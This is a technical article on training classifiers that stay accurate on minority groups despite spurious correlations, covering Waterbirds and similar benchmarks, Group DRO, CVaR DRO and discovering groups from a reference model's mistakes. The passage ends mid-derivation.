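# Robust optimisation against spurious correlations with automatically discovered groups

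## Spurious correlations and why average accuracy hides them

A classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs or sentences into classes, can have high average accuracy and still fail repeatedly on one kind of example. The cause is often a spurious correlation, where a property of the input accompanies the right answer in most of the training data without determining it, and the classifier learns to rely on that property. Practitioners can largely fix this once someone has identified the misleading property and labelled every training example for it. Robust optimisation with automatically discovered groups is a family of methods that try to fix it without this information. They search the training data for groups of examples on which a model fails, then train a model to do well on the worst of those groups.

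### The Waterbirds images

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Waterbirds are seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, and all other species are landbirds. The background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

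The bird is the core feature, the property of the input that determines the label. The background is the spurious attribute, which is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) generalises this by treating every input as the product of core features, whose relation to the label stays fixed, and attributes, whose distribution may change between training and use. A group is one combination of label and spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four. The table gives the size of each group, from *ExMap* (2024), and its test accuracy after standard training, as measured in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

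| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 72.6% |

A rule that used only the background to classify the bird would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. The background is most misleading for waterbirds on land, because 98.4% of the training images with land backgrounds show a landbird, whereas 85.2% of those with water backgrounds show a waterbird.

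### What the average leaves out

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given $n$ training examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, it looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model and $\ell$ is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example has the same weight, so each group's weight is proportional to its size. Average accuracy is likewise the mean of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the data, and comes to 97.3% for the figures in the table.

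Sagawa and colleagues got the same 97.3% average accuracy from their own ERM model, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. Suppose a model has that 40% error rate on waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the data. That is about 22 mistakes in 4,795 images. Correcting all of them would raise average accuracy by just under half a percentage point, and a rise of only 0.64 points in the error rate on landbirds on land would cancel the gain. ERM minimises loss rather than the number of errors, so the trade-off in training is not exactly the same, but the groups have the same weights. ERM therefore puts very little pressure on the model to correct these mistakes.

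The arithmetic only partly explains the failure. When Sagawa and colleagues trained their network until it fitted the data, it classified every training image correctly, including waterbirds on land, so it was not sacrificing accuracy on one group to gain it on another. The failure appeared only on new images, presumably because a large network can fit the 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land individually without learning a rule that generalises. The trade-off becomes visible in training when something stops the network from fitting every image. With a strong penalty on large parameters, ERM reached 97.6% accuracy on the whole training set but 35.7% on its worst group. After a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 7.1% in training and 6.7% in testing, while average test accuracy was 93.8%, close to the 95% that the background alone would give.

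Hence the measure that the field reports beside the average. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g} \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g} \mathbb{1}[f_\theta(x) = y]$$

where $D_g$ is the set of test examples in group $g$. Each group counts once, whatever its size, and *Let Samples Speak* (2025) still sets out the goal in these terms.

Reporting the minimum group accuracy is justified by how data change between training and use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks for such changes, defines subpopulation shift as the case where all the groups met in use were already present in training but in other proportions. If $P_g$ is the distribution of examples within group $g$, then training data come from a mixture $\sum_g q_g^{\text{train}} P_g$ and later data from $\sum_g q_g^{\text{test}} P_g$, with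 the same $P_g$ and different weights. Waterbirds has such a shift, since its test set divides each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds. The model with 97.3% average accuracy scores 85.9% when its group accuracies are weighted by the test counts in the table. Papers seldom print that second figure, since Sagawa and colleagues weight by training shares when they report an average, and others follow them. The accuracy on the worst group is a lower bound on the average accuracy for any proportions of these groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) applies the same reasoning to the training loss.

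On the same Waterbirds images, ERM's worst-group accuracy is 57.3% in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), 60.0% in the run described above, 72.6% in Liu and colleagues and 76.8% in *ExMap*. Part of the spread comes from differences in how ERM was trained. Liu and colleagues chose the settings and stopping time that gave the best worst-group accuracy on held-out images, which already favours the rare groups. A fifteen-point gain over ERM therefore means little unless the reader knows how the ERM baseline was trained.

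### The other standard datasets

Three more datasets appear in most of the literature. In every dataset, average accuracy is respectable but worst-group accuracy is poor. The groups differ between datasets, however, in ways that matter for any algorithm that has to find them. The accuracies below are for ERM, as reported by Liu and colleagues.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Smallest group in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
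|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | waterbirds on land, 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| CelebA | blond or not blond | gender | blond men, 1,387 of 162,770 | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| MultiNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction | negation words | entailment with negation, 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| CivilComments | toxic or not toxic | mention of an identity | depends on the version; groups overlap | 92.6% | 57.4% |

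CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs in which gender and blond hair are naturally correlated. About 2% of the men in the training set are blond, compared with about 24% of the women, so gender is strong evidence about the label only for men. The test set contains 180 blond men, so the result for one photograph can change the worst-group accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

In MultiNLI each example is a pair of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who supplied the data tended to use negation to write contradictions, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" in the second sentence became a cue for contradiction. Group size is a poor guide to ERM's failures here. Entailment with negation is the smallest of the six groups, yet ERM classifies 80.4% of it correctly, compared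 with 67.9% of neutral pairs with negation.

CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled for toxicity and for whether they mention each of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Koh and colleagues, whose version has 269,038 training comments, pair each identity with each toxicity label and take the lowest accuracy over the resulting sixteen groups. A comment that mentions both Muslims and women belongs to two groups, so the group sizes do not add up to the total. The version that Yang and colleagues use has 148,304 training comments, with 1,003 in the smallest group.

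On CivilComments, ERM mostly fails by missing toxicity, which is the rarer label. In Liu and colleagues' breakdown, it scores lowest on toxic comments that mention Christians. Seven of the eight toxic groups score below every non-toxic group, and the eighth ties with the lowest non-toxic group. Classifiers also flag harmless comments because they mention a minority, which is the failure usually described for this dataset. Liu and colleagues remark that simply balancing the two labels in training gives about the same worst-group accuracy as Group DRO, and Yang and colleagues' classification of subpopulation shifts does not count CivilComments or MultiNLI as a case of spurious correlation. Success on these two datasets is therefore weaker evidence that a method has dealt with a misleading cue.

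These older benchmarks are still in use. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) evaluates on Waterbirds, CelebA and three other image datasets. *UNMASK* (2026), which studies text classifiers, reports accuracy on the worst-performing of the same sixteen CivilComments groups.

### Why not label the groups by hand

A known group is one that people have defined by naming the spurious attribute and marking which examples have it. Most remedies start from known groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares a range of correction methods, all but one of which require a group label for each example.

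One obstacle is the cost of annotation. At least ten crowdworkers reviewed each CivilComments comment for toxicity, which makes some 2.7 million judgements for the training comments in Koh and colleagues' version. The identity mentions then needed separate crowdsourced votes. This may be affordable for a dataset of ordinary size, but the cost grows with every example and every attribute to be checked.

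The other, more serious obstacle is that somebody must first discover the spurious cue. Labelling the groups in MultiNLI takes almost no work, since a search for four words is enough, but only after somebody has found that negation is the cue. Waterbirds labels take no extra work because the people who made the dataset chose the backgrounds. In a new application, nobody has found the cue or put it there deliberately. Labelling only one cue is also unsafe when the data may contain others. UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars, has two cues, the background and an object beside the car. In the experiments of *ExMap*, standard training lost 8.2 points of accuracy when only the background was unusual and 14.2 when only the object was. Retraining with labels for the background alone cut the first loss to 0.3 points but raised the second to 29.2.

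### The steps the methods share

A discovered group is one that an algorithm infers from the data or from a model's behaviour, without group labels on the training examples. Methods that use discovered groups differ considerably in detail, but nearly all follow the same four steps.

1. Obtain a signal of failure. Usually this means training a reference model, most often by ERM, and recording its mistakes, its losses or its internal representation of each example.
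2. Turn the signal into a grouping of the training data. The grouping may be as crude as a division into right and wrong.
3. Train a model robustly on those groups, for instance by upweighting the examples in the failing ones, which means giving them larger loss weights or sampling them more often.
4. Choose the final model from the many that different settings and stopping times produce.

Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu and colleagues, is about the simplest example. They train a reference model by ERM, stop it early, and then train a second model that upweights the training examples the first misclassified. They choose the settings by worst-group accuracy on held-out examples. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rises from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy drops from 97.3% to 93.3%.

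*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* follows the same steps with a different signal. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rises from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the majority groups falls by one to two points. The detection step flags about twice as many images as the minority groups contain, but most of the gain remains because upweighting an ordinary image by mistake does little harm. The result comes from one training run on one dataset, so we can't put much weight on the size of the gain. The method's tolerance for inaccurate grouping is more interesting, and it is consistent with JTT, where only 19.1% of the Waterbirds error set belongs to the worst group.

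Methods that train without group labels often still use them to choose settings. Liu and colleagues, for example, choose the settings for JTT on a group-labelled validation set, and labelling even that set requires someone who already knows the spurious cue. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* compares its own method with eight earlier ones. One uses group labels in training, four, including JTT, use them only for validation, and three, including plain ERM, need none.

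## Minimising the worst loss, over groups and over single examples

The standard objective for training on grouped data is Group DRO. It takes the groups as given, but many discovery methods run it on the groups they find. Liu and colleagues treat its accuracy with known groups as an upper bound for methods that have no group labels.

### The Group DRO objective

ERM prepares a model for one distribution, the one that produced the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts from a whole set of distributions that might occur in use and minimises the expected loss under the worst of them. If the set is too broad, its worst member may be a distribution that would never occur, and the model gives up accuracy to guard against it. Group DRO keeps the set small by admitting only mixtures of the $m$ groups in the training data:

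$$\min_\theta \max_{q \in \Delta_m} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on the training examples of group $g$, and $\Delta_m$ is the set of all non-negative weights that sum to one.

The inner maximum ranges over infinitely many mixtures, but a single group always attains it. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, and it equals the largest when all the weight falls there. Suppose four groups have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. An equal mixture has a loss of 0.5, and no mixture has a loss above 0.9, which is the loss of the third group alone. The objective therefore simplifies to

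$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

The groups must not overlap, because the training algorithm assigns each example to only one. In their CivilComments experiments, Liu and colleagues replaced the sixteen overlapping groups with four, defined by the toxicity label and whether the comment mentions any identity.

### How the algorithm shifts weight between groups

An obvious way to minimise the worst loss is to find the worst group, train on it for a while and look again. Sagawa and colleagues shift the emphasis more gradually. They keep a weight $q_g$ for each group and update the weights and the model's parameters in turn:

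1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each, draw an example from it and compute the loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where the step size $\eta_q$ controls how fast the weights change.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

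The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simplified version that updates all four groups at once. Each group starts with a weight of 0.25, the losses are those from the example above, and the step size is 1.

| Group | Loss | Old weight × exp(loss) | Weight after one update | Weight after ten updates at the same losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.276 | 0.16 | below 0.001 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.305 | 0.17 | below 0.001 |
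| Third | 0.9 | 0.615 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 0.556 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Dividing the third column by its sum, 1.753, gives the new weights. The next gradient step then reduces $0.16L_1 + 0.17L_2 + 0.35L_3 + 0.32L_4$, so the two failing groups now have two thirds of the total weight, up from half. If the losses never changed, nearly all the weight would eventually collect on the third group. In real training, that group's loss falls as its weight grows, and weight shifts to other groups. Each weight depends on the sum of the group's past losses, so one unlucky batch does not change it much.

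For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps approaches the best achievable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Their bound on the error grows slightly faster than the number of groups, which is a reason not to divide the data too finely. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Their algorithm's running time differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

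A greedy variant replaces the gradual weights with a cut-off. It chooses a fraction $\alpha$ and minimises the average loss of the worst $\alpha$ share of the groups, which we can write as

$$\min_{\theta,\beta}\; \beta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_g\big[\max(0,\, L_g(\theta) - \beta)\big]$$

where $\beta$ is the cut-off. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and the four losses above, the third and fourth groups get a weight of 0.5 each, the other two get nothing, and the objective equals 0.85. At $\alpha = 0.25$ only the worst group counts, as in Group DRO. The weights now jump, however. If the fourth group's loss fell from 0.8 to 0.15, its weight would drop from 0.5 to zero in a single step. Sagawa and colleagues observed instability in an earlier algorithm of this greedy kind, which picked the group with the worst average loss at every step, and they credit the gradual update with both the stability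 and the convergence proof.

### When the network fits every training example

The Group DRO objective has little effect once a network fits all its training data. Losses cannot be negative, so if the average training loss is zero, every group's loss is zero, and the same parameters are optimal for both ERM and Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues ran into this problem when they fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI. On CelebA, both methods reached nearly perfect training accuracy on every group but only 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group.

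They tried two ways to stop the networks from fitting every training example. One was to raise the coefficient of the penalty on the squared size of the parameters from the usual 0.0001 to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. The other was to stop training early, after one pass through the data for the image datasets and three for MultiNLI.

| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM, worst group in testing | Group DRO, worst group in testing | Group DRO, worst group in training | Group DRO, average in testing |
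|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | usual | 41.1% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 94.7% |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 85.1% | 91.8% |
| Waterbirds | usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 74.2% | 93.2% |
| MultiNLI | usual | 65.7% | 66.4% | 99.0% | 82.0% |
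| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 81.4% |

Regularisation and the worst-group objective complement each other. When a network can't fit every training example, ERM concentrates the errors in the small groups, so adding regularisation to ERM lowers worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. Group DRO spreads the errors more evenly across groups. Regularisation also makes training accuracy a better guide to test accuracy. Without that, equal training losses across groups would mean little for test accuracy.

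Sagawa and colleagues write that the two methods perform alike when networks fit the training data perfectly, but on Waterbirds, with the usual settings and perfect training accuracy, Group DRO was almost 17 points ahead. The right kind of regularisation also depends on the model. They tried seven penalty strengths on BERT, and none improved worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI.

Practitioners have to choose the amount of regularisation. Liu and colleagues found that choosing settings by average accuracy typically led to weaker penalties and longer training. Under these conditions, the worst-group objective loses its effect.

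### Group size and fixed weights

Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalise worse than large ones. In the Waterbirds model above, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and testing for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Equal training losses would therefore leave unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding a term that depends on the group's size $n_g$:

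$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

The constant $C$ is tuned, and 2 worked best on the Waterbirds validation images. At that value the added term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. To balance the two groups, the smaller group's training loss must be about 0.23 lower than the larger group's. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps between groups were smaller, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. The same term would have no effect in ERM, because it would add a constant to the average loss.

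A simpler alternative to Group DRO is to weight each group by the inverse of its size and keep the weights fixed. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two methods, choosing the penalty and stopping time for each by worst-group validation accuracy. Upweighting reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO. These differences are about two of the reported standard errors on Waterbirds and one and a half on CelebA, so the case for changing weights is fairly weak on images. The case is strong on MultiNLI, where upweighting scored 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, and Group DRO scored 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal weighting overemphasised the rare group, which on this dataset is not the one that ERM gets wrong most often.

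For any convex problem, there are fixed weights for which the Group DRO solution is one of the minimisers of the weighted loss, but finding them requires solving the Group DRO problem first. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which the Group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a worst loss of 1.0.

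Group DRO also tolerates some error in the groups, which matters when they have to be discovered. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels with five other attributes: wearing lipstick (which is related to gender), eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. With the hair label, these define 64 groups. Group DRO trained on them scored 78.9% on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the true groups and 37.8% for ERM.

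### Whether reweighting can improve on ERM

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) argue that the CelebA failure is general, not peculiar to one network and one dataset. They consider every method that gives each training example a weight and repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss, whether the weights stay fixed or change during training. This class includes ERM, fixed upweighting and Group DRO.

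The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Gradient descent then changes the parameters by

$$\theta^{(t+1)} - \theta^{(t)} = -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} \big(\langle \theta^{(t)}, x_i \rangle - y_i\big)\, x_i$$

Each change to the parameters is a linear combination of the training inputs, whatever the weights $q_i^{(t)}$ are, so the parameters can move only in the directions that the inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one reachable point fits all the labels, and any method whose training loss goes to zero must end there. Suppose two examples have inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ and labels 1 and −1, and the parameters start at zero. The third parameter never moves, so the only reachable solution is $(1,-1,0)$. A larger weight on the first example makes the first parameter converge sooner but does not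 change where it ends.

Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide, fully connected networks with squared loss, which behave almost like linear models during training. If the example weights converge to positive values, the reweighted and ERM networks' predictions differ in the limit by order $d^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the width. A penalty on the parameters changes this only if it prevents the training loss from becoming small. If the loss can still fall below $\epsilon$, the predictions end within order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of those from ERM without a penalty.

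Classification needs a different argument, because the usual logistic loss approaches zero but never reaches it, and the parameters grow without limit. In a linear model, their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary, and again the weights make no difference. The result for networks is weaker, since it requires a penalty and guarantees agreement with the corresponding max-margin classifier only where the latter's margin exceeds a constant times $(-\log 2\epsilon)^{-1/2}$. This threshold shrinks very slowly with the training loss $\epsilon$, and cutting the loss from 0.01 to 0.000001 lowers it by only 45%.

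The theorems fit the CelebA result well and the Waterbirds result badly. On Waterbirds, Group DRO stayed well ahead of ERM after 300 passes through the data, although both fitted every image. This does not contradict the theorems, since ResNet-50 is a convolutional network that started from pretrained weights and was trained for a finite time, but it does show that their conclusion does not hold for every network that fits its data. The Waterbirds model with the strong penalty also did much better than ERM on the worst group, while classifying 99.1% of the training images correctly. It need not be another exception, because the theorem's condition is about loss, and a penalised network can classify nearly everything correctly while its losses stay well above zero.

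Zhai and colleagues tested their claims with a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits. ERM, fixed upweighting and Group DRO converged to the same parameters unless a penalty was large enough to keep the training loss above zero. The theorems do not cover early stopping. Zhai and colleagues accept that it helps on some easy tasks, but argue that reweighting still fails to beat ERM significantly in real applications. In many of the benchmarks they cite for this, the test data come from sources absent in training, which is a harder problem than a change in the proportions of groups seen in training.

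So the result is best read as a warning against training for too long with too little regularisation, whether the upweighted groups are discovered or known. Zhai and colleagues also point to remedies other than reweighting, such as more training data, a better pretrained starting point, or a loss that enforces larger margins on smaller groups.

### Group DRO in private and clinical training

Two papers from 2026 apply Group DRO with known groups and report new problems with its weights. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, add differential privacy, a guarantee that the trained model reveals little about any single training example. Private training usually clips each example's gradient, shortening it if it exceeds a set length, and then adds noise. Clipping can undo the group weights. If a minority example's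 gradient has length 1 and the limit is also 1, a group weight of 20 has no effect, because clipping cuts the weighted gradient back to 1.

Their method applies the weights to the sampling rather than to the losses. A group with a weight of 0.35 supplies 35% of each batch, and the algorithm adjusts each group's clipping limit to how heavily it samples that group, so that the privacy guarantee stays the same. On a CelebA task, worst-group accuracy was 16.7% with ordinary private training, 28.3% with weighted losses and 64.4% with the new method. The label in this task is gender, so these figures are not comparable with those for hair colour above. On bank fraud data, the new method reached 46.3% against 44.9% for weighted losses. That difference is within the variation between runs, and both figures are below chance for a two-class problem. Privacy also limits how much any very small group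 can contribute to an update, whatever its weight.

Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, question whether the group with the highest loss is the right one to favour. Their groups are patients who underwent the same combination of medical tests. Some combinations carry little information about the outcome, and the loss for those patients will stay high whatever the model does. Group DRO may keep adding weight to such a group and neglect another that could still improve. Konti and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the lowest loss $L_g^\star$ that the group can reach, and minimise the worst excess loss:

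$$\min_\theta \max_g \big\{ L_g(\theta) - L_g^\star \big\}$$

Suppose the lowest reachable losses for the four groups in the worked update are 0.05, 0.1, 0.85 and 0.2. The excess losses are then 0.05, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.6. One update from equal weights gives new weights of about 0.21, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.36, so the fourth group's weight rises and the third group's falls, even though the third had the highest raw loss.

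On three medical datasets, Konti and colleagues report reductions in worst-group loss of up to 79% compared with existing methods. Their method also changes how groups share a representation, so the new objective does not account for the whole reduction. Each group's lowest achievable loss is also hard to estimate. They train separate models within each group, measure the models' loss on held-out patients and subtract a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for smaller groups. The difficulty they describe is likely to be worse when an algorithm finds groups by looking for high loss, since it can easily collect examples that no model would get right.

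### Dropping the groups: CVaR DRO

If nobody can supply groups, the most direct substitute is to apply the worst-case objective to single examples. CVaR DRO does this. The name comes from conditional value at risk, a measure of the average loss in the worst cases. For a chosen fraction $\alpha$, it minimises

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta, \alpha) = \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell_i(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \;\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1$$

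The cap on each weight prevents a single example from getting all the weight. The examples with the highest losses get the most weight, so the objective equals the average loss over the worst $\alpha$ share of the examples. With $\alpha = 0.2$ on Waterbirds, the 959 images with the highest losses get a weight of 1/959 each and the rest get zero.

CVaR is appealing because its guarantee needs no group labels. If a group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, putting equal weight on its members satisfies the cap, so the group's average loss cannot exceed the CVaR objective. This holds for every group of that size, even those nobody has thought of. To cover the waterbirds on land, $\alpha$ must be at most 0.012.

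When Liu and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for worst-group validation accuracy, the chosen value was far above the smallest group's share of the data on two of the three datasets they analysed. They chose 0.2 for Waterbirds and 0.5 for MultiNLI, where the smallest groups make up 1.2% and 0.7% of the data, so the guarantee does not cover those groups. $\alpha$ matched the smallest group's share only on CelebA. Compared with ERM, CVaR DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 3.3 points on Waterbirds, 3.1 on CivilComments and 0.1 on MultiNLI. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 64.4%, but average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.5%. Group DRO with known groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on CelebA, with an average of 92.9%.

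To find out why, Liu and colleagues recorded which examples were in the worst $\alpha$ share during training. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land that fell in the set fluctuated, sometimes falling to 20%. Even if the set held all 56 waterbirds on land, over 94% of it would be other images. On CelebA the set was the same size as the minority group but contained only 13% of it. On MultiNLI the worst group's presence in the set declined steadily.

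A set of examples defined by their current losses is inherently unstable. When training concentrates on the examples with the highest losses, those losses fall and other examples take their places, so the first ones lose their weight before the model has learned a rule that covers them. Group DRO avoids this because an example keeps the weight of its group even after its own loss has fallen. Just Train Twice avoids it by fixing its error set before it trains the final model. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of recomputing the error set during training on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50 passes through the data, 86.8% at every 30, 72.1% at every 20 and 77.1% at every 10. Frequent updates lowered accuracy substantially, although the decline was not perfectly regular and the experiment covers one dataset.

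High losses also have causes other than a misleading cue. A mislabelled photograph, for example, can stay among the worst examples throughout training.

### When the worst case leads back to ERM

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) predates these experiments and studies objectives that let an imagined adversary reweight single examples, as long as the new distribution stays within a set distance of the training distribution. The distance is measured by an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The paper identifies a more basic problem, that such an objective can lead back to the classifier that is best for the training distribution, and proves three results on when it does.

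The first result concerns the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The adversary can raise this loss only by moving weight onto the mistakes, and the size of the increase depends only on the number of mistakes. Under CVaR, a classifier with error rate $e$ has a worst-case error of $e/\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1, so the classifier with the lower average error also has the lower worst-case error, unless both have reached the maximum.

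A classifier that misclassifies all 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, and nothing else, has an error rate of 1.2%. One that misclassifies 2% of every group has an error rate of 2%. With $\alpha = 0.2$, their worst-case errors are 5.8% and 10%, so the first classifier does better on the objective, even though its worst-group accuracy is zero and the second's is 98%. Choosing settings by this worst-case error is therefore the same as choosing them by average accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, CVaR DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 62.0% on Waterbirds and 36.1% on CelebA when they chose settings by average accuracy, compared with 75.9% and 64.4% when they chose them by worst-group accuracy.

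The second result of Hu and colleagues covers the smoother losses used in training, such as the logistic loss. If the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, some solution of the robust objective makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. Suppose class A is more likely than class B for some input. If the model predicted B, the A examples would have the higher loss, and the adversary would give them at least as much weight per example. A would then still outweigh B, so predicting B could not be optimal. This result is less worrying for spurious correlations than it sounds. In Waterbirds the bird determines the label, so the best classifier for the training distribution is right on every group. The difficulty on this dataset comes from limited data and imperfect learning, which the result's assumptions rule out.

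The third result covers binary classification with limited data and any differentiable model. In this setting, every solution that gradient descent could settle on under the robust objective is also a stationary point of ERM with a different loss, one that is steeper where the loss is high. A steeper loss can produce a different classifier, as the CelebA figures for CVaR DRO suggest. But ERM with this loss still minimises an average over the training distribution, and the steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

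Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. They instead make all the examples in a group share one weight, as Group DRO does. In twelve comparisons using linear models, they measured the error under the worst reweighting of the groups. Shared weights gave a lower error than ERM in eleven of them, while separate weights did so in two. On the Adult dataset, the worst-case error was 30.4% for both ERM and separate weights and 19.1% for shared weights, while ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. Some advantage was to be expected, since the shared-weight version optimises for this kind of reweighting.

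Adversarially reweighted learning instead restricts the weights by having a second model compute them from each example's features and label. Hu and colleagues leave the restriction to the user, who groups the data by class, sub-category, or time and place of collection. They state that this grouping should come from the user's knowledge of how the data might shift, not from the data.

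## Finding groups from a first model's mistakes

Hu and colleagues wanted people to supply the groups. The alternative is to find them from the data, most simply by training a reference model and checking which examples it gets wrong. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) still describes this as a common strategy for data without group labels.

Finding groups from a first model's mistakes depends heavily on how long that model has trained. Early in training it makes mistakes on all kinds of examples, and by the end it may make none on its training data. Somewhere in between, its mistakes fall mainly on the examples where the spurious attribute points to the wrong label.

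### Why a network learns the easy cue first

The evidence for this intermediate stage comes largely from *Learning from Failure*, in which Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in 99% of the training images, while colour and digit were unrelated in the test images. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on data without the correlation. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, although in the training images the digit predicted the colour as well as the colour predicted the digit. The same asymmetry appeared in photographs with added distortions, where the correlation reduced accuracy at naming the object from 80.0% to 22.7%, but accuracy at naming the distortion only from 99.6% to 98.3%.

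A correlation does harm only if the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the core feature. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) reports a similar difference in chest X-rays. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned which source the image came from, whereas a network trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of learning the health condition.

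Nam and colleagues also plotted the training losses. In the harmful case, the loss on examples that follow the cue drops quickly to zero. The loss on examples that go against it first rises, and begins to fall only once the other loss is close to zero. In the harmless case, the two curves are almost indistinguishable. The rise makes the mistakes useful, because for a while the network gets worse on exactly the examples that a discovery method is meant to find.

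A linear model shows where the rise comes from. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the core feature always agree with it. The spurious attribute agrees with it in a share $\alpha$ of the examples. Write $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ for the strengths of the two features, meaning their squared sizes. If the parameters start at zero, the first gradient step moves each one in proportion to the average of the label times the feature. The margin, which is positive when the prediction is right, is then proportional to

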